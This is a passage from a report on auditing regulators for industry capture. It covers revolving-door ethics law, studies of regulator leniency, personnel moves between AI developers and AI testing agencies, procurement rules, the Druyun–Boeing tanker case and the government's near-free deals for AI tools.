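| MMS safety inspectors, 2010 | Gifts, and inspections of a future employer | Promised more ethics training and controls such as a two-year waiting period, shortly before its abolition |
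| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Attention to costs, too high a burden of proof and missing records | Rejected the first two criticisms and ordered staff to document such decisions |
| Southwest, 2008 | Closeness to the airline; a waiting period for inspectors who join one | Restricted airlines' use of recently departed inspectors from 2011 |
| 737 MAX, 2021 | Guidance on new technology and oversight of delegated work, in 14 recommendations | Accepted all 14, though the IG found further weaknesses in its oversight of Boeing in 2024 |
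| Accelerated approval, 2025 | Better records of meetings, and set criteria for sending difficult cases to an internal council | Accepted the first and rejected the second |

The NRC and the FDA both agreed to keep better records but resisted criticism of their judgement or limits on it. Better records are worth having, even if an IG might see this as a poor result. If the FDA now writes down what companies ask for in meetings, the next IG to examine a disputed approval can compare those requests with the agency's decision.

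## Checking the revolving door

The Lake Charles inspector broke a rule by discussing a job with a platform contractor, but the IG could not prove that the talks had made him lenient. The same difficulty comes up with the revolving door, the movement of staff in either direction between a regulator and the firms it regulates.

American law on the revolving door mostly sets rules based on dates and relationships, such as when officials must withdraw from a matter (recusal) and what they may not do for a time after leaving (a cooling-off period). Researchers have tried to measure whether the revolving door makes officials more lenient toward industry, and their results conflict.

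### Arriving from a company

Suppose an engineer leaves an AI developer to join a government agency that tests AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* explains that the criminal conflict-of-interest law covers only the financial interests she still has. Separate ethics regulations can require her to withdraw from a matter because of her past job, even if she has sold all her shares.

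The main regulation covers employers an official left within the past year. She should stay out of a matter in which her former employer is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt her impartiality, unless her agency authorises her to take part. The period is two years if the employer gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning that she might join the government.

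Some presidents have asked more of their appointees. President Obama's ethics pledge of January 2009 barred his appointees for two years from matters involving their former employers, and President Biden used a similar pledge. President Trump revoked Biden's pledge on his first day back in office in 2025.

All these rules on past employers cover matters that involve specific parties, such as a test of one company's model, but not general policy. If the engineer no longer holds shares in her old company, she can spend her first week helping to design the test that it and every other developer must take. She may honestly prefer tasks that its models do well. An IG who searched only that company's files for her name would miss this work, so the search has to include drafts of general standards.

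### Shares and waivers

Section 208 of the United States Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice or recommendations counts as taking part. The ban also covers the interests of the official's spouse, minor children and business partners, of any organisation the official serves as a director or employee, and of anyone the official is negotiating with for a job.

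This ban is broader than the rule on past employers, because a "particular matter" can include a regulation that affects a whole industry. If our engineer kept her shares, she could not help design the test. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees the executive branch's ethics rules, exempts interests it considers too remote or too small to matter.

Recruits from AI companies are likely to face an awkward combination of rules. Section 209 forbids anyone outside government to top up an official's salary, but lets the official stay in a former employer's pension or stock bonus plan. An engineer who leaves a developer for the agency can therefore lawfully keep a stake in the developer, but section 208 then bars her from much of the work the agency hired her to do. She can sell the stake, withdraw from the work or ask for a waiver.

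The test for a waiver depends on the job. For most officials, whoever appointed them must decide in writing, in advance and after full disclosure, that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of their work. For temporary officials on advisory committees, the appointing official instead certifies that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. So, as the law is worded, an agency's need for a regular employee's rare expertise cannot justify a waiver for a large shareholding.

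The Code of Federal Regulations' *Consultation and notification regarding waivers* requires an agency to consult OGE, "when practicable", before granting a waiver, and to send OGE a copy of every waiver it grants. The public learns of a waiver only if someone knows to ask the agency for it. Anyone can ask, but the agency may black out information that freedom-of-information law protects.

An IG can check when a waiver was signed, whether OGE received a copy, and whether the official disclosed everything. A waiver signed after the official had started work on the matter does not excuse the earlier work. The judgement that an interest was "not so substantial" is much harder to challenge, because the law sets no figure.

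Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. TRAC, a project that compiles federal enforcement records, listed two in the 2026 financial year, as of August, in *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. That could mean that officials obey the law, or that prosecutors decline cases or bring other charges. In any case, an IG who finds a breach should expect the agency, rather than a court, to deal with it.

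### Looking for the next job

Section 208 applies once an official is "negotiating" for a job or has an arrangement about one. OGE's regulations apply earlier, requiring officials to withdraw from a company's matters once they begin "seeking employment" there. That can mean sending a CV or responding to an approach with anything other than a refusal. If an official sends a CV and hears nothing for two months, they no longer count as seeking employment there. Senior officials who file public financial disclosures must also tell their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate.

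Darleen Druyun, an Air Force official, went to jail for breaking these rules in her dealings with Boeing. The rules do not cover an official who only hopes for a job, so an evaluator who plans to apply to a developer next year does not have to notify anyone or withdraw from work involving that developer.

The lobbyist Jack Abramoff, who spent 43 months in prison for fraud and conspiracy, said that once he or his staff had mentioned the possibility of a future job to congressional aides, "that was it, we own them". According to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, he added that the aides would even think of favours that had not occurred to him. Abramoff had reasons to exaggerate his influence, and he was talking about Congress, not a regulator. But the hope of a job can influence officials without any bargain, so an investigator would have very little to find.

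The best records for an IG are notices to the ethics office, recusal memos, and emails with recruiters on agency accounts. Recusals are also worth checking against the case files, because an official who told the ethics office but not the colleagues who assign cases may have kept working on matters the recusal covered.

### After leaving

Section 207 limits what former officials may do for their new employers. Its main limits for the executive branch are:

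| Who | How long | What the former official may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Permanently | Contact the government for someone else, to influence a matter between specific parties that he or she worked on personally and substantially |
| Anyone | Two years | Do the same for matters that were under his or her official responsibility in the last year of service |
| Senior officials | One year | Contact the old department or agency for someone else to seek official action on any matter |
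| The most senior officials, such as Cabinet secretaries | Two years | Do the same, and also lobby top officials elsewhere in the executive branch |
| Senior and most senior officials | One year | Represent, help or advise a foreign government or political party that is trying to influence the US government |

None of this stops an evaluator from taking a job with a developer the day after testing its model, or from advising the developer behind the scenes. The evaluator can explain how the agency scores its tests, which of its managers dislike conflict and what argument worked last time, as long as someone else contacts the agency.

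Congress could have banned such advice. Its one-year limit on work for foreign governments covers "advisory activities" as well as representation (Congressional Research Service, 2007). There is a decent argument for treating companies differently, since a ban on advice would keep many former officials from working in their field at all and would be hard to enforce. But as a result, section 207 restricts former officials' access to the agency without stopping them from selling their knowledge of it.

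Another exception in Section 207 lets former officials contact the government solely to supply scientific or technological information, if they follow procedures that the agency accepts. An AI agency may well need to discuss a broken test with a former evaluator who now works for a developer. But a technical objection can also be the most effective kind of lobbying, as in the invented case of the softened test result, so the agency should log these contacts.

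A few laws temporarily bar officials from taking certain jobs. Some officials who handled contracts of more than $10 million may not take pay from the contractor for a year, and a bank's senior examiner may not work for that bank for a year. Congress has passed nothing similar for people who test AI models.

The permanent ban applied to Spencer Barasch, the former SEC enforcement chief who wanted to represent Stanford. His case was easy to prove because he had asked for permission three times. IGs have more trouble with former officials who never ask, because an agency has no routine way of learning whom they advise.

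### Do officials go easy on future employers?

There are two main views of how the hope of a job in industry affects a regulator's staff. One is that it makes them lenient, because they want companies to like them. The other is that it makes them tough, because companies want to hire skilled people and leniency doesn't demonstrate skill. Three American studies tested these views on different professions.

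deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Enforcement was generally tougher when the lawyers later joined law firms that defended clients against the SEC. For lawyers based in Washington, they found some evidence of leniency.

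That mostly favours the view that officials show off their skill. But law firms also hire the best lawyers, who would have won more whatever they hoped to do next. The study also covers only cases that the SEC brought, so it leaves out what happened in Fort Worth, where the enforcement staff let Stanford carry on by not bringing a case.

*The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses a large collection of public CVs to track moves between banks and state or federal bank regulators, and compares them with the number of enforcement actions in each state. More staff left the agencies for banks when enforcement was intense, and more people joined the agencies then too. If staff were trading leniency for jobs, one would expect more of them to leave for banks when enforcement was light.

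They concluded that the pattern looked like what they called "regulatory schooling", in which staff learn complicated rules in government and then sell that knowledge to banks, rather than a trade of favours. Regulatory schooling still gives officials a reason to make the rules more complicated than they need to be. The study also uses totals for whole states, which would hardly change if an examiner spared one bank and then joined it.

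*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) uses better data on individual decisions. Patent examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide large numbers of applications, and some later join the law firms that file them. The study could therefore compare how an examiner treated a future employer with how the same examiner treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated that employer. Examiners' approval rate was roughly 10 percentage points higher for applications from their future employers. They were also more lenient to other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. The extra patents seemed to be lower quality, since later patents cited them less often.

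This is the strongest evidence of the three, because an examiner's general ability or strictness cannot explain why they treat one firm better than another. Even so, examiners may approve a firm's applications because they admire its work, and want to join it for the same reason. That is less likely to explain the whole effect, because examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them, and more so in years when firms were hiring.

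The studies need not contradict each other. Leniency is probably more tempting when the future employer wants a favorable decision from the official and few others are watching. A patent firm wants its patents approved, hardly anyone notices a single approval, and an examiner gains little by refusing. An SEC lawyer has more reason to be tough, because the lawsuits are public and law firms that defend companies want to hire someone who knows how to win them.

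AI testing gives evaluators reasons to be both rigorous and lenient. Finding a serious flaw in a model impresses the developer's engineers, who may well offer the evaluator a job as a result. But the same developer would prefer the agency to rate the flaw as "moderate" and leave it out of the published report. If the patent result carries over, an IG should look harder at ratings and publication decisions than at the tests themselves. Nobody has yet done a similar study of AI evaluators, and there are too few of them for the statistical methods that worked for patents.

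### An invented caseload

A small number of cases can mislead an IG in either direction. The hypothetical example below covers an agency's cases against companies. "Closed" means that staff closed the case without a finding against the company, and "easy" means that the company's own records can settle it.

| Cases | Staff who later joined industry | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 of 60 closed (83%) | 80 of 120 closed (67%) |
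| Easy | 45 of 50 closed (90%) | 45 of 50 closed (90%) |
| Hard | 5 of 10 closed (50%) | 35 of 70 closed (50%) |

The top row looks bad. The gap is 16.7 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would vary by chance, is

√(0.833 × 0.167 ÷ 60 + 0.667 × 0.333 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points.

The gap is therefore about 2.6 standard errors. If the two groups closed cases at the same rate, a gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. An IG could easily present that as a report's main finding.

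But the gap disappears when the cases are split by difficulty. Both groups closed 90 per cent of their easy cases and 50 per cent of their hard ones. The future leavers closed more overall because five-sixths of their cases were easy, compared with five-twelfths of everyone else's.

Before clearing them, the IG needs to know who assigned the cases. If a computer assigned them at random, the uneven mix was due to chance. If a manager gave easy cases to junior staff, and junior staff leave more often, the mix also has an innocent explanation. But if staff chose their own cases, those who wanted jobs in industry may have avoided the hard ones so as not to upset anyone there. Splitting the cases by difficulty would then hide the behaviour the IG was looking for. The manager may also have wanted a job in industry, and have steered the hard cases away from people who would pursue them.

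If the officer who handled a case rates its difficulty after closing it, a hard case that was dropped could be labelled easy. The IG should have someone else grade the cases, using only the papers that existed on the day they were assigned and without knowing who handled them.

The figures for hard cases are also weak evidence, because the future leavers handled only ten of them. The margin of error on that comparison is about 33 points either way, so the future leavers might be much more lenient or much tougher. And if three people handled most of those 60 cases, one unusual officer could account for the result. The calculation of 2.6 standard errors would then overstate the evidence, because it treats every case as independent.

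A better comparison would follow the patent study. For each officer who left, the IG would compare the officer's cases against the company that later hired him or her with the officer's other cases. With 60 cases, only a handful may involve a future employer. That is too few for statistics, so two specialists could instead read each one, without knowing the officer's name or later job, and say whether they would have closed it.

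### Moves between AI developers and governments

Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director of CAISI in 2026, but switched to Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork. MeriTalk relayed the Washington Post's account that Burns had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

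A past job at Anthropic does not legally disqualify anyone. The usual remedy would have been for Burns to stay out of Anthropic's matters for a year. That would handicap the head of an agency that deals with only a few developers, so a department could reasonably prefer somebody else. But the administration was also in a running dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described "the latest confrontation" between them in June. An IG could test whether ethics or the dispute had decided the matter by checking how the department treated candidates from other developers.

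Fall resigned as head of CAISI in July, after three months. A Commerce official said at the time that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting head.

People have also moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic. The institute signed an agreement with Anthropic to test its models while she was director. If she worked on that agreement personally and substantially, Section 207 permanently bars her from contacting the government on Anthropic's behalf to influence it. It does not stop her from telling colleagues how the institute works. Nothing public suggests that she has broken any rule, and her job at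 Anthropic was to promote beneficial uses of AI, not to handle government testing.

By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a story that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

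Kratsios was a managing director of Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, before he joined the administration in 2025. The Commerce Secretary reportedly invited him to help manage CAISI about a year after Kratsios took office. By then the one-year rule on former employers had probably stopped applying to him. The rule is meant to lapse after a year, but ties to former colleagues can last longer.

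#### The Sacks waivers

The best-documented conflict of interest in American AI policy concerns David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He kept his role at his firm, Craft Ventures. Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and the firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related holdings, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks himself.

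In March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave David Sacks a waiver for matters affecting the digital-asset industry as a whole, according to The Lever. A second waiver, which *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dates to June, covered his AI holdings. Sacks sold shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, The Public's Radio reported.

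Kathleen Clark, a law professor who specialises in government ethics, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. In Sacks's favour, waivers are common for temporary officials, and he gave up a great deal. The figure of 400 is a poor measure of how much money was at stake, since many of the investments may have been small and many technology firms now have some tie to AI.

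Outsiders could not work out the amount for themselves. The legal test is whether the remaining interest was too small to affect his work, which depends on its size and on his total wealth. The March waiver was published, but senators pointed out in a letter to OGE that his financial disclosure form was not public, so nobody could verify the facts in the waiver (Senate Banking Committee). Trump had dismissed OGE's director a month before the waiver, and no IG covers the White House, so the main check on the adviser was the President's own lawyer.

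Sacks was a "special government employee", a temporary official who may work no more than 130 days in a year. A private employer may pay such officials for their time in government, which section 209 forbids for regular staff. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren noted that the rules are looser because the work is short-term, and that any day with more than trivial work counts towards the limit. An official influential enough to shape policy with a phone call can still have a large effect within that limit.

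He resigned from the post in March 2026, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. But in June, Axios still described him as "stepping back from day-to-day involvement". He also co-chairs the President's council of advisers on science and technology, where the easier waiver test for advisory committees applies.

#### Britain and the EU

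Britain's AI Security Institute recruited heavily from AI developers from the start. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and in 2025 she took on a second role as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The institute could hardly have tested advanced models so early without people like them. But people trained by developers therefore wrote many of its methods. Kwak thinks this sort of shared background can make a regulator more lenient without anyone noticing.

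Britain's rules on jobs after government rely more on advice than law. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as Prime Minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The committee that vetted such jobs published its advice, which told him not to use privileged information, lobby the government for two years after leaving office, or advise the companies on bids for government contracts. The condition on bids went further than section 207 because it covered work behind the scenes. But the committee could not punish anyone who ignored its advice, and the government abolished it that month and gave its work to other bodies. More junior officials apply to their own departments, which publish much less.

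European Commission staff must report new jobs for two years after they leave, and the Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests, or impose conditions on it. The annual list it publishes covers only senior officials. Many of the EU AI Office's technical specialists are contract staff far below that rank, so their moves to and from developers are hard to trace from outside. An auditor with access to the Commission's personnel files could count those moves in a few days.

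### Expertise, pay and waiting periods

An AI agency cannot avoid the revolving door entirely, because few people outside the developers have built or tested the most advanced models. An agency that refused to hire from industry would have to rely on what developers told it, which may be more dangerous than the revolving door itself. A former insider knows which tests a company runs privately and can tell when its explanation of a bad result makes no sense.

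Recusal is also harder to manage when there are only a few companies. If four of an agency's twelve evaluators used to work for the developer whose model is due for testing next, a strict rule would remove a third of the team, perhaps the third that understood the model best. As a compromise, the agency could let them explain how the model works but bar them from choosing the tests, setting the rating or editing the report. An IG could check this from the edit history.

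Long cooling-off periods may deter researchers from joining an agency in the first place, particularly in AI, where two years out of the field covers several generations of models. Lucca and colleagues found that bank regulators were already keeping staff for shorter periods, especially the better educated. A ban on joining any developer would probably make that worse for an AI agency. A narrower ban would do less harm. For example, evaluators could be barred for six months or a year from working for a company whose model they had rated. The agency could pay them during that time, as private firms often do when they keep departing staff away from competitors.

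Higher pay helps agencies recruit staff and lets them stay longer. It is less convincing as a way to prevent leniency towards developers, because no government will match what developers offer. An evaluator who could triple her salary by joining a developer still has a reason to please developers after a 20 per cent rise.

Disclosure is the least expensive check, and an agency can start it without a new law. The agency could keep a register of each evaluator's former employers, remaining shares and recusals, and publish a version without private financial details. It could also ask departing evaluators where they are going, and ask again a year later. Disclosure alone doesn't prevent leniency, and publishing names could expose honest staff to accusations whenever a rating favors a company. But without a register, an IG has to reconstruct evaluators' job moves from social media before investigating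 whether those moves affected ratings.

None of the American rules was written for an evaluator who joins a developer and remembers the agency's secret test tasks. Even an honest evaluator may find it hard not to use that knowledge when helping to train the next model, and the agency's scores would then overstate how safe that model is. Recusal and lobbying bans don't prevent this. The agency can replace the tasks the person knew, and an IG can check how long that took.

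## Auditing purchases from firms the government also assesses

A regulator can come to depend on a company by being its customer, even if none of the regulator's staff want to work there. It then has to judge whether a product is safe while paying for it or using it for almost nothing.

### Two kinds of customer

Suppose an agency that tests AI models gives its staff an assistant made by a developer whose models it tests. A year later, staff use it to write reports and sort evidence. If testers then find a serious flaw in the underlying model, the agency's managers must either keep using a product that their own experts call unsafe or take it away from everyone, and they will have to explain why they bought it. This can affect the result even if nobody is corrupt. Managers might ask for one more round of checks before publishing, without noticing that they would have skipped it for another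 company's model.

When another part of government is the customer, the testers themselves lose nothing if the model gets a bad rating. But a defence department that has built the model into its operations could lose a lot, and it has far more political weight than a small testing agency. Its officials might ask the testers to delay or narrow a finding on national security grounds, which may be valid.

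A government customer in a dispute with its supplier might also welcome a bad safety rating that supports its side. According to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 27 February 2026, while the military reportedly kept using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran. An auditor should therefore look for ratings that rose or fell after a call from the customer.

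If the regulator buys from a firm it also assesses, a single inspector general can compare the purchase records with the test records. If another department is the buyer, the regulator's inspector general can see what that department told the testers, but a different inspector general audits the contract files.

Buying from a company also has safety advantages. People who use a product every day find faults that formal tests miss, and a contract can give the government rights to logs and testing that it could not otherwise demand.

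### Working through a contract file

Auditors usually follow a purchase in the order it happened, because each decision limits the next.

| Stage | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the need | The specification fits one company's product, or someone wrote it after the company made an offer | Staff had seen a useful product and described what it did |
| Limiting competition | The agency approached only one company and did little market research | Only that company had the necessary security approval, or the deadline was real |
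| Scoring the bids | Scores changed after the panel had finished, or a senior official overruled it | The panel had misread a bid, and the file explains the correction |
| Agreeing the price | The price is far above or below that of similar products | The agency needed extra security work, or the company was offering a discount to win customers |
| Changing the contract | The price or the amount of work grows soon after the award | The agency's needs changed |
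| Paying | The agency paid without evidence that the product worked | Staff checked the product but kept poor records |

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases in depth and found that sellers initiated some of them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not requested. Agencies can get new features quickly this way, but the contract may not cover what happens if the AI becomes less reliable. An auditor can look for the earliest document describing the need and check whether the company's sales staff visited before it was written.

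Agencies can limit competition for good reasons, but those reasons have to be true. In January 2024, GSA's IG reported that the agency had justified buying Chinese-made videoconference cameras with "misleading market research". The IG published a follow-up review in November 2026, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit Reports*. A simple test is to phone the companies the market research ruled out and ask whether they could have done the work.

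A faster way of buying can also reduce the agency's control over safety. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they used an existing contract for an AI planning tool because a new one would have taken too long. Under the existing terms, they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

Scoring needs people who understand the product. Veterans Affairs officials said they had struggled to write good scoring criteria because they lacked technical experts. When only one panel member knows the technology, the others are likely to follow that person's lead, so the auditor should collect the score sheet each member filled out before the panel met to agree on a result. The auditor should also check each member's past employers and shareholdings.

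Prices are hard to check even for ordinary goods. In an audit ExecutiveGov reported on in August 2026, GSA's IG tested the agency's price-comparison tools on 52 products. The old tool found complete prices for 12 and its replacement for 11. A contracting officer who writes that a price is "fair and reasonable" may have had very little to compare it with. Agencies can still refuse a price that looks absurd. The Army rejected a price of about $300,000 per vehicle per year for an AI system, according to a summary of GAO's report in k4i's *Six Ways Federal Agencies Keep Getting AI Procurement Wrong*.

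Staff cuts have made the later stages harder to police. In its yearly review of the agency's biggest problems, the GSA Office of Inspector General (2025) found that contractors were waiting up to five months for changes to their contracts. On one building project, the agency's entire team had left and the contractor did not know whom to contact. In 2023, the IG found that staff did not always enforce their plans for checking contractors' work, and two years later GSA had still not fully fixed this. Those checks matter more for AI than for most products, because a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The auditor should ask whether anyone tested the product again after each update.

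### Purchasing rules during a rewrite

Most federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). In April 2025 President Trump ordered a complete overhaul of it, and agencies began working from temporary replacement texts. In June 2026 the council that writes the FAR proposed permanent versions of 20 parts, some of which went beyond the temporary texts, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). A later batch was open for comment until 19 October, as PRIA's *Revolutionary Trilogy Continues With FAR Simplification* noted. An auditor therefore has to find out which text the agency was using on the day of each decision.

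The core rules on procurement integrity are more stable because Congress put them in a statute. Before an agency awards a contract, officials may not reveal a company's bid or the agency's assessment of the bids, and companies may not obtain this information. If an official working on a competitive purchase approaches a bidder about a job, or a bidder approaches the official, the official must promptly report it in writing and either reject the possibility of a job or withdraw from the purchase. The rewrite of the FAR also kept its ban on gifts from contractors, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*.

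The duty to report job contacts does not apply to a deal that an agency negotiates with a single company, because the statute defines a procurement as a competitive purchase with money that Congress has appropriated. The criminal law on personal conflicts of interest still applies.

Another set of rules deals with organisational conflicts of interest, where a contractor's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage. They cover three kinds of conflict, each of which could easily arise in AI testing:

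- **Unequal access to information.** A contractor that runs secret tests for the government also sells models, and learns what the tests contain.
- **Biased ground rules.** A company helps write the specification for a testing contract and then bids for it.
- **Impaired objectivity.** A laboratory helps a developer prepare a model for release, and the government then pays the same laboratory to assess it.

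An agency can exclude the contractor, make it separate the two teams or give the conflicting work to someone else. In 2022 Congress told the FAR Council to update the rules on such conflicts, and a proposal published in the Federal Register in January 2025 would move those rules into a new subpart of the FAR's part 3, which covers improper business practices. But the overhaul of part 3 left that proposal to a separate rulemaking, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*.

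The rules address the risk that a contractor's other work could bias what it does for the government, and even an updated version would not cover the risk that buying from a company could bias the government's judgment of that company. An IG would have to raise that risk as a weakness in the agency's own management.

The overhaul may also leave outsiders with less information about contracts. The June proposals would end mandatory public announcements of contract awards above $5.5 million, according to ASA's *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

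### Darleen Druyun and the Boeing tankers

Darleen Druyun managed the Air Force's purchasing programme from 1993 until she retired in November 2002. In 2000 she asked Michael Sears, Boeing's chief financial officer, to help find jobs for her daughter's boyfriend and then for her daughter. Boeing hired both, according to the statement of facts that the U.S. Department of Justice (2004) published when Sears pleaded guilty.

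In 2002 Druyun was overseeing talks to lease 100 refuelling tankers from Boeing for about $20 billion. She was also looking for a job. On 26 August she formally withdrew from matters involving Lockheed Martin, Boeing's main competitor, but she did not withdraw from Boeing's. The events that followed took about two months:

- On 3 September her daughter sent Sears an encrypted email urging him to recruit her mother. Two days later she sent him a list of what Druyun wanted from a job.
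- On 17 October Druyun met Sears alone at Orlando airport. She told him that she had not withdrawn from Boeing matters and that they should not be discussing a job. They then discussed one, including the salary and signing bonus.
- On 18 October Sears told colleagues about the "non-meeting" and recommended a formal offer.
- On 22 October Druyun took part in a Pentagon meeting about a fair price for the tankers.
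- On 5 November she finally withdrew from Boeing matters, and met Sears again the same day.

She started at Boeing in January 2003 on $250,000 a year, with a $50,000 signing bonus. That was more than double her Air Force pay, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Journalists began asking about the lease and Druyun's new job that summer, and Boeing hired outside lawyers to investigate. Before the lawyers interviewed her, Druyun emailed Sears a version of events that left out the Orlando meeting. Boeing dismissed them both in November. The Defense Department IG's criminal investigators worked on the case with the Air Force and the FBI.

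The Los Angeles Times' *Jail Term Is Seen for Druyun* (2004) reported that Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiracy in April 2004 under a deal that protected her daughter from prosecution. At first she insisted that she had broken the rules only technically and had always protected the government's interests. She then failed a lie-detector test that the deal required, and admitted helping Boeing. The prosecutor called it "a parting gift to Boeing", according to Fox News' *Former Air Force Official Gets 9 Months in Boeing Contract Conspiracy*. She also admitted inventing diary entries to support her earlier story.

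She confessed that she had agreed to a higher price for the tankers than she thought appropriate and had given Boeing what she believed was a competitor's confidential pricing. She also admitted choosing Boeing for a $4 billion upgrade of C-130 transport aircraft when an objective official might have chosen another company.

On 1 October 2004 a judge sentenced Druyun to nine months in prison, followed by seven months in community confinement and three years of supervised release. She also had to pay a $5,000 fine and do 150 hours of community service, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Former US Air Force Official Sentenced After Pleading Guilty* (2004). Sears received four months in prison and a $250,000 fine in 2005. Boeing paid $615 million in 2006 to settle the government's claims over both the Druyun case and Boeing's misuse of Lockheed documents in a rocket competition.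 Congress stopped the lease, and the Air Force asked the IG to review every Boeing contract that Druyun had overseen since 2000, according to Government Executive's *Air Force acquisition chief won support of ex-colleagues before sentencing* (2004).

The best evidence of Darleen Druyun's motive was in Boeing's emails and her own confession, so an ordinary contract audit would probably have missed it. But auditors had already warned that buying the tankers would be cheaper than leasing them, and uniformed Air Force officials opposed the deal, according to Tufts University's *The Boeing Tanker Case*. Those objections were reason enough to re-examine the price. An IG could also have asked why she had withdrawn from matters involving Lockheed but not from those involving Boeing, which employed her daughter.

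Former colleagues praised her in letters to the court. An official can be respected and good at the job and still do favours, so an audit should not depend on colleagues' opinions of the person who made the decision.

### Near-free AI for the government

In August 2025 GSA offered each agency ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year. A few days later it offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Both offers are part of OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates technology deals for the whole government. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI, making it available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

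Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the deals already tie agencies to one product through habit, though they may not do so technically, because people build their work around a tool and don't want to switch, FedScoop reported. She also pointed to the FAR's warning against "buying in", where a company bids below cost and expects to make up the loss on later changes or follow-on contracts.

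So far the renewals have been milder than critics feared. GSA announced that OpenAI's new deal runs for 27 months from October 2026, with half-price usage and no minimum order. According to GSA's *Buy SI* ("SI" is its term for "super intelligence"), by 25 November Anthropic was offering 40 per cent off until January 2029. Google, xAI and Perplexity were still charging less than 50 cents per agency, on offers that end in February or March 2027. Paying only for use makes it easier for an agency to leave. But a percentage discount protects the agency only if the company cannot raise the full price, so an auditor should check whether the agreement limits increases.

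GSA credits its AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings and says they reach roughly 3.5 million employees. That comes to about $400 per employee, but agencies saved that much only if they would otherwise have bought the same tools at full price for all those people, and many probably would not have.

The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Plan* includes a review of these estimates and of whether OneGov has measurable targets. The office did not list a OneGov audit among the reports it published between late August and 10 November 2026. It has reason to be sceptical, because in 2023 it found that a GSA automation programme lacked evidence for its claimed savings.

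A small competing AI company, Ask Sage, protested to GAO that the $1 ChatGPT offer was not normal commercial practice and risked locking agencies in. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) dismissed the protest without deciding either point. GSA had made the offer by changing an existing contract with a reseller, Carahsoft, and GAO does not generally review such changes. Ask Sage also sold through Carahsoft, so it counted as a supplier and had no standing to argue that the change went beyond the original contract. GAO dismissed a matching protest about Claude the same day. The IG is therefore the obvious body to examine the prices.

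The Defense Department's deals are larger. DefenseScoop reported that by mid-July 2025 the department had made awards worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, Google and xAI. They are "other transaction agreements", which the Federal Acquisition Regulation generally does not govern. The department can negotiate them more flexibly, and they attract companies that dislike the usual rules on accounting and intellectual property. GAO has found that they also risk reducing accountability and transparency.

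GAO looked at these four agreements only briefly. In June 2026 the Defense Department's IG began checking what had happened to earlier AI recommendations, including some on how the department buys AI. That evaluation, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026), is not meant to review the agreements themselves. (DoW stands for Department of War, the department's secondary name.) Neither office had published a full review of the agreements by late 2026.

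### Free access, computing credits and joint research

A developer can also give an agency free use of a model, cloud computing credits or its researchers' time. If the agency pays nothing, there may be no bids, price analysis or contract file. Federal laboratories can accept money, staff or equipment from a company under cooperative research agreements, which the law does not treat as purchases. Some departments, including Commerce, may also accept gifts that help their work.

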